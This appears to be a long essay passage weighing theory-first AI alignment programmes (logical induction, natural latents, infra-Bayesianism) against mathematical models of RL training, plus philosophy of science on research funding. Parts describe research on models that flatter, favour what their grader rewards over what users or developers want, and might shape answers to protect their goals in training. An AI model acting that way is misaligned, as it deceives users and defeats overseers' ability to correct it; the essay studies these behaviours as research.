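The best-known argument for working on theory first comes from a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2018 account of its plans, Nate Soares, then its director, described its aim as deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, a child asks how infinity plus eight can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too. Students today can answer because later mathematicians defined when two infinite collections have the same size and showed that subtraction doesn't work for such sizes.

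The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers are confused about basic concepts such as "agent" and "goal", and this blocks progress on making advanced AI safe.
2. Putting these concepts into mathematics removes the confusion.
3. Experiments on present systems may not carry over to more capable ones.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, defended the first two premises in his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?* Suppose engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking information by radio, so they make sure the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary may still be able to read the secret. For example, if the inner signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio sends its square, the correlation is zero, but the radio reveals 0.92 bits. If the engineers require zero mutual information instead, no adversary can learn anything from the radio.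 Wentworth calls a definition that cannot be exploited in this way a "true name". He thinks alignment needs true names for concepts such as human values, because a powerful AI would exploit any gap between a rough definition and what people meant.

The example shows how valuable the right definition is, but it doesn't show that researchers must find it before experimenting. Engineers built useful steam engines for a century before Carnot. MIRI answers that those engineers could learn from exploding boilers, whereas people may not get a second chance with a dangerous AI.

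The second premise is the weakest. Kelvin's theory of vortex atoms was thoroughly mathematical, but the mathematics didn't make anyone less confused about matter. Formalising a concept shows what follows from a definition, but researchers still have to find out whether the definition fits.

Some experimenters accept the third premise. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (pursuing hidden goals), said in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that such tests were now its second priority, because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". But it responded by studying how trends in training shape behaviour rather than by turning to ideal agents. Theorems about ideal agents may not carry over to future systems either, so the premise is a reason to doubt both kinds of evidence.

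### Turing, Shannon and the missing failures

Supporters of theory often cite Alan Turing, who defined computation in 1936, years before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer. Another common example is Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows with certainty from the one before. Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by listing every possible continuation, marking each final position as a win, loss or draw, and working backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. He estimated that a machine checking a million continuations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He therefore also proposed searching only a few moves ahead and scoring the positions reached, which is roughly how Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

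MIRI's researchers conclude that if you can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, you don't yet understand it. That is a useful test, but Shannon and Turing both had advantages that agent foundations lacks. Shannon was studying chess, which has exact rules, so everyone could agree on what perfect play meant. Turing was analysing something familiar, a clerk calculating with pencil and paper. Alonzo Church had independently defined computation in a very different way, and Turing showed that the two definitions agree. Researchers in agent foundations have no comparable agreement on what an agent is.

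Such lists contain only successes. A fair list would include vortex atoms and some of the uses of information theory in psychology. It would also include catastrophe theory, a real branch of mathematics about sudden changes, which its supporters applied in the 1970s to prison riots and stock market crashes. Critics replied that many of these models had little connection with data. Nobody can use the successes to estimate a new programme's chances without knowing how many such attempts failed. The achievements of particular programmes are more informative.

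### Logical induction

Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to give every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof. A mathematician who thinks an unproved conjecture is 80 percent likely therefore breaks its rules, and the theory offers no guidance on what to believe before a proof or disproof is found. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed a solution in *Logical Induction*, which MIRI released in 2016.

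"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each day the reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical statements, and each share pays $1 if its statement is true. A separate process keeps proving theorems. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling that a computer can run in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible winnings grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit its prices.

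Suppose the prices of a statement and its negation both stay at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each every day for a total of $1.20 and will owe only $1, because the two can't both be true. It gains 20 cents a day forever, so these prices fail the criterion. In the long run the two prices must add up to $1.

Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. The program combines all the traders into one, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to price changes.

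Many desirable properties follow from this one criterion. The prices approach consistent probabilities. If a computer can efficiently list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high prices promptly, often long before their proofs appear. For very distant digits of π, where no efficient method finds a pattern, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent. This counts as unification under an earlier check, because people had wanted these properties separately and didn't know whether one reasoner could have them all.

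The program is far too slow to use. Even for 20 statements priced to the nearest cent, an exhaustive search would have to consider about 10⁴⁰ combinations. The criterion also concerns only the long run, which is a problem faster computers wouldn't solve. The paper proves that a reasoner still satisfies it after any change to a finite number of its prices, so a reasoner could believe nonsense for a billion days and still meet the criterion. Because no finite record of behaviour can show that a system fails, applying the criterion to real AI would require a version with guarantees for limited time.

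### Natural latents

Wentworth's own programme begins with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds tend to form the same high-level concepts because of how the world is organised. If this is true, an AI may have a concept close to our "tree" or "person" that researchers could hope to find. Otherwise, when we give the AI an instruction about people, it may have no concept that matches what we mean by "person".

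Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to define when two minds must share a concept. Suppose an agent observes two quantities, X₁ and X₂, and explains them with a hidden variable Λ. In the simplest exact version, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

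For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, and nobody knows which. Let X₁ be one series of flips and X₂ another. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because once you know it, the first series doesn't help you predict the second. It meets the redundancy condition only approximately, but the approximation improves quickly with more flips.

| Flips in each series | Chance that the majority suggests the wrong bias |
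|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% |
| 101 | Less than one in a billion |

Suppose another agent makes the same predictions but uses a different hidden variable, M, which meets the mediation condition. The main theorem is that Λ must then be a function of M, so anyone who knows M can calculate Λ. In the exact case, the proof starts from the fact that the two series are independent given M. Λ can be worked out from either series, so it is independent of itself given M. Only a constant is independent of itself, so M fixes the value of Λ. For instance, if M were "the bias and the result of the first flip", you could recover the bias by ignoring the flip.

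Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, extends this to cases where the conditions hold approximately. It also shows that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation, so what was a vague hope about shared concepts is now a question with a definite answer.

However, the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations, and that a natural latent exists, which is often not the case. Suppose two warning lights are each on half the time and agree 90 percent of the time. The only variables you could work out with certainty from either light alone are constants, and a constant can't explain the 0.53 bits of information the lights share. Whether most everyday concepts are natural latents is therefore an empirical question, and the theorem is no evidence that they are. Findings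 that different neural networks develop similar representations are suggestive, but they depend on how researchers measure similarity, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian reasoner spreads its belief over a list of hypotheses, and the usual guarantees assume that the truth is on the list. An agent in the real world can't satisfy this, because the world is larger than the agent and contains it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this. A hypothesis can leave part of the world open by allowing a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy whose expected result is best in the worst case. In symbols, it picks the policy π that maximises:

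min over μ in the set of E_μ[U | π]

Here μ is one of the distributions and U is the agent's utility.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989, before infra-Bayesianism existed. Kosoy and Appel contributed a theory of how an agent following it should learn and update its beliefs, which is difficult, as an example shows.

An urn has 90 balls. Thirty are red, an unknown number y are yellow, and the rest are black. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $90. If it isn't, the agent learns this and must bet on red or black, winning $90 if the bet is correct.

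| Plan | Expected winnings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red if the ball isn't yellow | $30 + y | $30 |
| Bet on black if the ball isn't yellow | $(60 − y) + y | $60 |

The agent plans to bet on black, then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is now worth $30 and a bet on black $0, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

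An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by keeping track of how much the yellow outcome contributed to the expected payoff under each distribution, which is y dollars for a distribution with y yellow balls. It adds this amount to the value of the remaining outcomes without rescaling their probabilities. Betting on black is still worth $60 and betting on red at least $30, so the agent keeps to its plan.

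Kosoy and Appel have since proved limits on how much such agents lose while they learn in certain settings. But planning for the worst case can make an agent very cautious, and the results depend heavily on which distributions the set includes. If the set allows every possible world, every action may look equally bad.

A later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, implied that an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, even if the computation simulates someone in pain. This rule came from the mathematics rather than from anyone's beliefs about agents, and Kosoy has looked for versions without it. It looks like false structure, which is a warning sign, although the formalism was precise enough to reveal the problem.

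### What outsiders have used, and where the programmes stand

| Programme | Use outside the original group | What would count against using it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | A 2023 theory of decision-making for agents with limited computing power | Capable systems whose beliefs simple traders can go on exploiting without harming the systems' reasoning |
| Natural latents | Mostly other alignment researchers | Everyday concepts that fail both conditions, even approximately |
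| Infra-Bayesianism | Few users beyond its authors and their collaborators | Simpler methods that learn as well when the truth isn't on the list |

The decision theory in the first row comes from Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer. Demski worked at MIRI, so even this use isn't fully independent. None of the three programmes has yet given engineers anything like the maximal update parametrisation, which lets them copy settings from a small model to a large one. Their best results are conceptual. Logical induction has the clearest one, because people can state the old problem without the new vocabulary.

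MIRI has largely stopped doing this kind of research. In 2024 it prioritised policy and public communication and parted with its agent foundations team, and in 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book calling for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. The main reason for the change was that they no longer expected technical research to succeed in time, which is a judgement about deadlines rather than the mathematics. Research has continued elsewhere. Appel and Kosoy published new bounds on learning in 2025, the same year as Wentworth and Lorell's paper, and the Iliad Fellowship was supporting mathematical alignment research in November 2026.

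### A framework tied to training runs

Other researchers have begun to build mathematical theories of how AI systems acquire their motivations in training. They study reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The basic idea, described in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, is that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The resulting motivations also depend on the model's tendencies before RL.

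Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with an equation that George Price derived for biological evolution. Give each answer a score s for some trait, such as flattery. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. The second accounts for changes in an answer's score, which can happen if researchers measure the trait inside the model. If the trait depends only on the answer, the second term is zero.

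Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer equally often, and the first two are flattering.

| Answer | Flattery score | Probability before | Probability after | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| B | 1 | 25% | 20% | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |

The covariance is 0.1, and flattery rises from 50 to 60 percent. This can happen whenever the reward favours answers that happen to be flattering, even if it doesn't depend on flattery itself. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker.

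Researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included someone's suggested answer. The suggestion was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then measured how often wrong suggestions swayed the model on 512 other questions, and the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

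This match is less impressive than it sounds because the equation is true of any change in probabilities, so it would have matched any result of training. Calculating ω also requires the model from after the training step. The experiment does show that researchers can estimate the terms from samples, which is useful for auditing.

A forecast needs an assumption about how rewards change probabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes one. If answers with a certain behaviour score g standard deviations above the alternatives, the log-odds of the behaviour, L, follow an equation like those that biologists use for competing populations. In the simplest case:

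dL/dt = κη g

Here κη is a constant that depends on the training method. If κηg is 0.05 per step, a behaviour that starts in 1 percent of answers reaches half of them after about 92 steps. One that starts in 0.01 percent also reaches half, but after about 184 steps. The Beam team compared forecasts of this kind with 318 training runs and found that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted its later frequency better than the starting frequency alone. The forecast could have failed, which makes it a process theory.

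### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

The most ambitious of these efforts is Trait Selection Decomposition, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare arguments that were previously only verbal. The team has checked it on several RL set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts accordingly.

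An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. A model can learn a separate skill for each training environment or a general strategy that transfers between them. Suppose there are 100 units of training, separate skills don't transfer, and training in one environment strengthens the general strategy a tenth as much in every other environment as it does in that one.

| Environments | Gain in each separate skill | Gain in the general strategy, per environment |
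|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.9 |

With one environment, neither has an advantage. With 100, the general strategy improves almost 11 times as fast. In the toy model, a rarer initial tendency to seek reward can also still win if training is varied enough. The result assumes that reward-seeking helps performance on average and transfers at least as well as separate skills do. It also assumes that getting better at one doesn't help with the other, which the post calls unrealistic.

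A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well but isn't reward-seeking. The same must be true of reading instructions carefully. More varied training could therefore favour general strategies without favouring dangerous ones, so an experiment has to measure the two separately.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of o3 from different stages of RL. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and later versions favoured what the grader rewarded more than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the prediction about variety, because the two models differ in many other ways. A better test would train copies of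 one model with equal compute on 1, 10 and 100 environments and compare how strongly each copy favours what its grader rewards. Still, vigji checked a leading group's result within months while on a training course, which shows how accessible the subject is.

### Who defines the traits?

Defenders of agent foundations can reply that these equations only apply once someone has chosen a trait. If "reward-seeking" is a confused concept, measuring it precisely won't help. The discussion under *Physics of RL* gives them some support. A reader asked which distinction the post was drawing, and the author replied that it was between acting in ways that earn high reward and thinking about the grading process. The reader found this confusing and argued that it combined two separate distinctions: whether an AI plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something it could change. Experienced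 researchers had this trouble with the concept, so the first premise of the case for theory describes a real problem.

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) makes a related argument about circuits in neural networks. Its author, an Iliad fellow, used to think of circuits as competing units of selection that still needed a formal definition. The essay concludes that deciding what counts as a circuit is the main problem, because different definitions give very different predictions.

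Defenders can add that the forecasts assume training continues to work roughly as it does now. An AI that understood its training might choose its answers to protect its goals. A forecast based on past rewards might then fail, even though Price's equation would still hold. It also seems unfair to expect a theory of future agents to match the experimental record of a theory about models that researchers can already train.

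These replies show a need for better concepts, but they don't show that the three programmes provide them. None of the programmes has produced a definition of reward-seeking that experimenters use. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, agrees that good concepts often have to come before good science, but suggests looking for concepts that match how training works. On that view, researchers could improve their definitions and experiments together.

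Natural latents are a good candidate for trying this. If reward-seeking is one underlying trait, researchers should be able to detect it from a model's behaviour on either of two sets of tasks alone. Once they know how strong the trait is, the model's behaviour on one set should add little to their predictions of its behaviour on the other. They could test both conditions by scoring many versions of a model on both sets. If the conditions roughly hold, agent foundations will have given experimenters a reason to treat reward-seeking as one trait. If they clearly fail, researchers should split it into several traits before measuring how training selects for it.

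## Decide how much effort to commit and when to stop

A framework can pass all the earlier checks and still be the wrong thing for a particular person to work on. How many people should develop it, and for how long, depends partly on what others in the field are doing.

### When a joint theory is worth joining

In *Why Pursue Unification?*, Harp and Khalifa argue that a research group can reasonably turn down a unified theory even if it is more promising than anything else the group could work on. Their argument is about whether to pursue a theory, which depends on costs, benefits and other people as well as the evidence.

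A theory that covers two fields usually needs work from people in both. One group builds what Harp and Khalifa call a hook, by using ideas from one field to solve a problem in the other. The group in the other field then has to latch onto the hook, usually by testing the theory on its own evidence. In 1937 Theodosius Dobzhansky built a hook by explaining population genetics, with its difficult statistics, in terms that field naturalists could follow. Ernst Mayr latched onto it by applying the ideas in Dobzhansky's book to the birds of New Guinea, and wrote an influential book of his own. Fisher's 1916 manuscript was also a hook, but neither of its referees latched onto it.

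Slightly rearranged, Harp and Khalifa's comparison is between two expected values:

- local work: p × L − c
- joint theory: r × [ k × U + (1 − k) × Q ] − C

Local work takes effort c and has probability p of producing something worth L. The joint theory takes effort C and has probability r of working in the group's own field. If it works there, it is worth U with the other group's acceptance and Q without it. The probability of acceptance is k, which Harp and Khalifa call the expectation of unification.

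Suppose the joint theory is certain to work, and a group that joins gets a net benefit of 10 if the other group also joins and 0 if it doesn't. Local work has a net benefit of 6, so joining is better only if the other group is more than 60 percent likely to join. If the theory has only an 80 percent chance of working, the threshold rises to 75 percent. If the theory is certain to work and a group that joins alone still gets 3, the threshold falls to about 43 percent.

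The other group faces the same decision. If each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to join, both stay with local work and get 6, although both would have preferred 10. A funder could fix this by promising 7 to any group that joins alone. Joining would then be better than local work whatever the other group did, so both should join and the funder should never have to pay. This works only if the funder can tell whether a group has really joined.

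Harp and Khalifa claim only that forgoing unification is sometimes rational. Someone might object that Newton, Maxwell and Einstein unified their subjects without waiting for partners. Harp and Khalifa reply that few scientists are that talented, and that even Einstein needed Arthur Eddington to test his prediction.

### Dividing a community between approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) considers the same kind of choice for a whole community. If all researchers pick the most promising approach, nobody is working on the alternative when that approach fails. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks the field was better off for it.

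In his model, N researchers can use either of two methods to solve a problem. A method with n researchers succeeds with probability:

p × (1 − e^(−an))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and a measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances add up. The best number of people for the more promising method is:

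n = [ aN + ln(p₁/p₂) ] / 2a

Suppose there are 20 researchers, the two values of p are 60 and 30 percent, and a is 0.2. The formula gives 11.7, so 12 people should use the more promising method.

| Researchers on each method | Better method succeeds | Other method succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| 15 and 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 76.0% |
| 12 and 8 | 54.6% | 23.9% | 78.5% |
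| 10 and 10 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 77.8% |

Moving eight people to the weaker method lowers the stronger one's chance of success by about 4 percentage points and raises the weaker one's by 24. In this example, everyone should use the stronger method only if the weaker one could never have more than about a 1 percent chance of success.

Kitcher also shows that selfishness can help. Suppose the researchers only want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. People leave the crowded method until nobody can gain by switching, which in this example leaves 15 researchers on that method and 5 on the other. Together, these prize-seekers have a 76 percent chance of solving the problem, compared with 59 percent if all the researchers choose the better method.

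The result changes if a method needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's second version, progress is slow at first as researchers join a method, then fast, then slow again. Suppose a weaker method reaches its full potential with six people, half with three, and 7 percent with one. If all 20 researchers use the stronger method, each has a 3 percent chance of the prize. Someone who switched alone would have a 2.2 percent chance, so nobody switches. But if six switched together, each would have a 5 percent chance, and the community's chance of success would rise from 60 to 90 percent. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can be useful because they can move a whole team at once. For the same reason, a funder may get more from one team of six than from single researchers working on six different frameworks.

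These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows p and a for a real framework. According to a project summary also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two of the model's key assumptions changes its behaviour qualitatively. The model is a good reason to keep some people on a second approach, but a funder can't use it to decide how many.

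### Does communication make a field settle too early?

Even a community that starts out divided may not stay divided for long. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one that they understand well. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so only those who favour the new one produce evidence about it. The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it both get unlucky results, each of which is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

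| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | After everyone shares results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody will discover the mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 16 percent. If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have been 0.56, and D would have kept testing the new treatment.

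Zollman then simulated communities of up to about ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each. In some communities everyone saw everyone else's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings found the better treatment more often but took longer. Philosophers now call this the Zollman effect.

However, the effect is strong only when the problem is hard. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. It also shrank in larger communities.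 With 100 researchers and the original success rates, full communication led to the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring always led to the right answer but took 1,977 rounds.

The effect therefore occurs only when there are few researchers, samples are small and rival approaches are hard to tell apart. Agent foundations seems to fit these conditions better than interpretability, where experiments are quick and many people can run them. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models.

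They also point out that it would be odd to share less data when data are scarce. It would be better to have some stubborn researchers who keep testing both options, or to require more data before anyone gives up on one. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise find that limiting communication is only one of several ways to avoid settling too early, and that improving accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

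Experiments offer some support for the general idea. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, cites several laboratory studies in which groups searching for a good solution sometimes did better with limited information, because their members tried more varied things. He concludes that diversity is valuable for hard problems but makes little difference for easy ones. He also notes that people may explore too little on their own, because the explorer bears the burden while the whole group benefits.

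Limited communication can also do harm when groups see different evidence. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute about burning. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning material gets lighter because it releases a substance, while the oxygen theory predicts that it gets heavier because it takes up oxygen. Half the simulated researchers measured changes in mass, which favoured oxygen, and the other half measured only gas. The groups ended up favouring different theories when they shared only what each theory predicted, but both came to favour oxygen when they also shared how strongly they supported each theory.

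A small field can get most of both benefits by publishing all its results promptly while paying a few people to develop a rival framework for a fixed period, whatever the early results are.

### Should alignment research have one paradigm?

People who want a paradigm for AI alignment mostly want the benefits of mature fields. In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a reader can usually tell what kind of result a paper contains and why it matters, whereas alignment readers often first have to work out which researcher's school a paper belongs to. With shared problems and standards, newcomers could learn faster and different groups would build on each other's work.

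The alignment researcher Adam Shimi accepts these benefits but argues against adopting a single paradigm too early. Paradigms in the natural sciences describe phenomena, whereas alignment is a search for the solution to a problem, which he summarises as making AIs well-behaved. He sees two simple ways to force this into one paradigm, and objects to both:

- **Study one basic concept, such as agency.** Even if a full understanding of agency would solve the problem, getting there could take decades or centuries. A field's first paradigm also tends to be badly suited to the questions that later turn out to be fundamental.
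- **Fix what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean.** Everyone could then work on the same clear problem, but it might be the wrong one.

Shimi would rather have several paradigms for each part of the problem, and have researchers who propose solutions state which meanings they assume. A commenter replied that this structure is itself an attempt to make the field more paradigmatic, and Shimi largely agreed. So he objects to settling on one set of assumptions too soon, not to shared structure. Kitcher's reason for dividing a community is similar, but alignment researchers may also disagree about what would count as success.

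Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks people misunderstand how a field gets a paradigm. He relies on Kuhn's claim that paradigms win by solving problems that the whole field regards as acute. On this view, researchers should find out which problems rival camps consider important, then use their own methods to solve some of those problems. Kwa disagrees with John Wentworth's advice that people in a preparadigmatic field should put a lot of effort into explaining their approach. He doesn't think a paradigm comes from everyone gradually agreeing on an average of their views.

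One reply to Kwa is that people may not recognise an impressive result if they don't understand the approach behind it. New paradigms also sometimes combine older ones, as Newton combined ideas from Kepler and Galileo, which he could do only because they had explained their work clearly. These are good reasons to explain a framework, but explanation isn't a substitute for results.

Kwa's standard is hard to apply in alignment because some approaches differ mainly in their predictions about systems that don't yet exist. Rival camps may disagree about whether a result on today's models is impressive. They can still write down in advance which results on current models would change their minds. If they can't name any, a proposed paradigm can't yet win their support, and funders should keep funding several approaches.

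### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The best-known account of when to give up on a framework comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who proposed in 1970 that people should judge a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory. A programme has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when predictions fail. Changing the belt is normal, so Lakatos judged a programme by the results of those changes.

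A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and observers confirm some of them. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's programme to predict that a comet would return, and astronomers saw it in 1758, after both men had died. A programme is degenerating if its supporters change it only to explain away results they already know.

A research programme can have a mixed record. Supersymmetric versions of SU(5) gave a better value for the weak mixing angle than the original theory did, but nobody has found the partner particles or proton decays they predict.

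Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher, objected that Lakatos's standard has no time limit. A degenerating programme might always recover, so its supporters can keep asking for more time. For example, in 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5, counted against this idea for a century. Then researchers discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms, about three-quarters with weight 35 and the rest with weight 37. A chemist who gave up on Prout's idea in 1860 was following the evidence, even though the idea was closer to the truth than it looked.

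Lakatos accepted that research programmes can be judged only in hindsight. He thought people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record, but that journals and funders could refuse to support them. This division is reasonable because a funder only has to decide whether the next year of work on a framework is likely to be worth more than a year of work on something else, not whether the framework will ever recover.

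### Milestones and outside use

Dated milestones are a practical substitute for Lakatos's verdict. A framework's developers write down what they expect to achieve by when, and the funder says what will happen if they don't. For a team of six, the agreement might look like this:

| Deadline | Milestone | If the team misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | A numerical prediction on which a rival framework disagrees | No new hires |
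| 12 months | A completed test of that prediction, whatever the result | Cut the team to three |
| 24 months | Two outside groups have used a result for their own purposes | End the funding and publish all data and methods |

The developers should choose the dates themselves, because they know the work best and can't later complain that the schedule was unfair. The funder can allow one extension in return for a new prediction. A missed deadline shows that the developers misjudged how fast the framework would progress, which is a good reason to trust their next forecast less, but it doesn't show that the framework is false.

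Counting outside use is a way to correct for the enthusiasm of insiders. By the time Kelvin gave up on vortex atoms, physicists had published dozens of papers about them, so a count of papers would have made the theory look healthy. An outside use should meet three conditions:

1. The users have never belonged to the original group or written papers with it.
2. They had a problem of their own before they heard of the framework.
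3. They would have had to do something different without it.

A citation in an introduction doesn't count. The maximal update parametrisation would do well on this test, because it saves engineers money whether or not they care about the theory. Logical induction would do worse, because someone who had worked at MIRI, where it was developed, co-wrote the 2023 theory that builds on it.

Outside use takes time, so a low count means little in the first year or two. Counting outside use also favours frameworks with quick practical benefits, and would have undervalued continental drift for decades. A funder can allow for this by keeping a small team on a framework that misses its milestones, if the framework addresses an important problem that nobody else is working on. But if progress needs a larger team, a small one will achieve very little, and it may be better to stop completely and leave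 good records for anyone who wants to restart.

Researchers can also test how well their field judges progress. They could list the results from five years ago that they now value most, then look up how people rated them at the time. If the early ratings were poor guides to later value, funders should give more weight to use outside the field and less to the field's current opinion.

### What theorems are worth when proofs are cheap

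Many frameworks in young fields have more theorems than experiments, so people often treat the theorems as signs of progress. AI has weakened this evidence. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

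STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for a similar reason. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which one of its authors explains the work. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

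These mathematicians and computer scientists were concerned with their own subjects, so it is an inference that the number of theorems in a framework is now weaker evidence of its worth. Suppose that a few years ago a good framework had an 80 percent chance of producing ten theorems in a year and a poor one had a 20 percent chance. Ten theorems would then have raised someone's confidence that a framework was good from 50 to 80 percent. If AI raises these chances to 95 and 90 percent, the same ten theorems raise that confidence from 50 to only about 51 percent.

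The inference applies less to theorems that answer questions people had before the framework existed, because the framework's developers couldn't have chosen those questions to suit it. Negative results also keep their value. For example, Sutter and colleagues' proof that an unrestricted alignment map can match almost any network to any algorithm would be just as important if a model had written it.

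When proofs take little effort, several of the earlier checks also become easier. A funder can ask a model to look for a proof that the framework fits everything, or to build a rival that unifies the same findings. Developers can derive predictions faster, so difficult mathematics is a weaker excuse for delay than it was in Tait's day. Checking whether a definition fits the world still takes measurements, though, and measurements haven't become cheaper at the same rate in every field.

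Funders could copy STOC's video rule at almost no cost by asking a framework's developers to explain, without notes, which assumption produces their main result and what would be left if that assumption were false.
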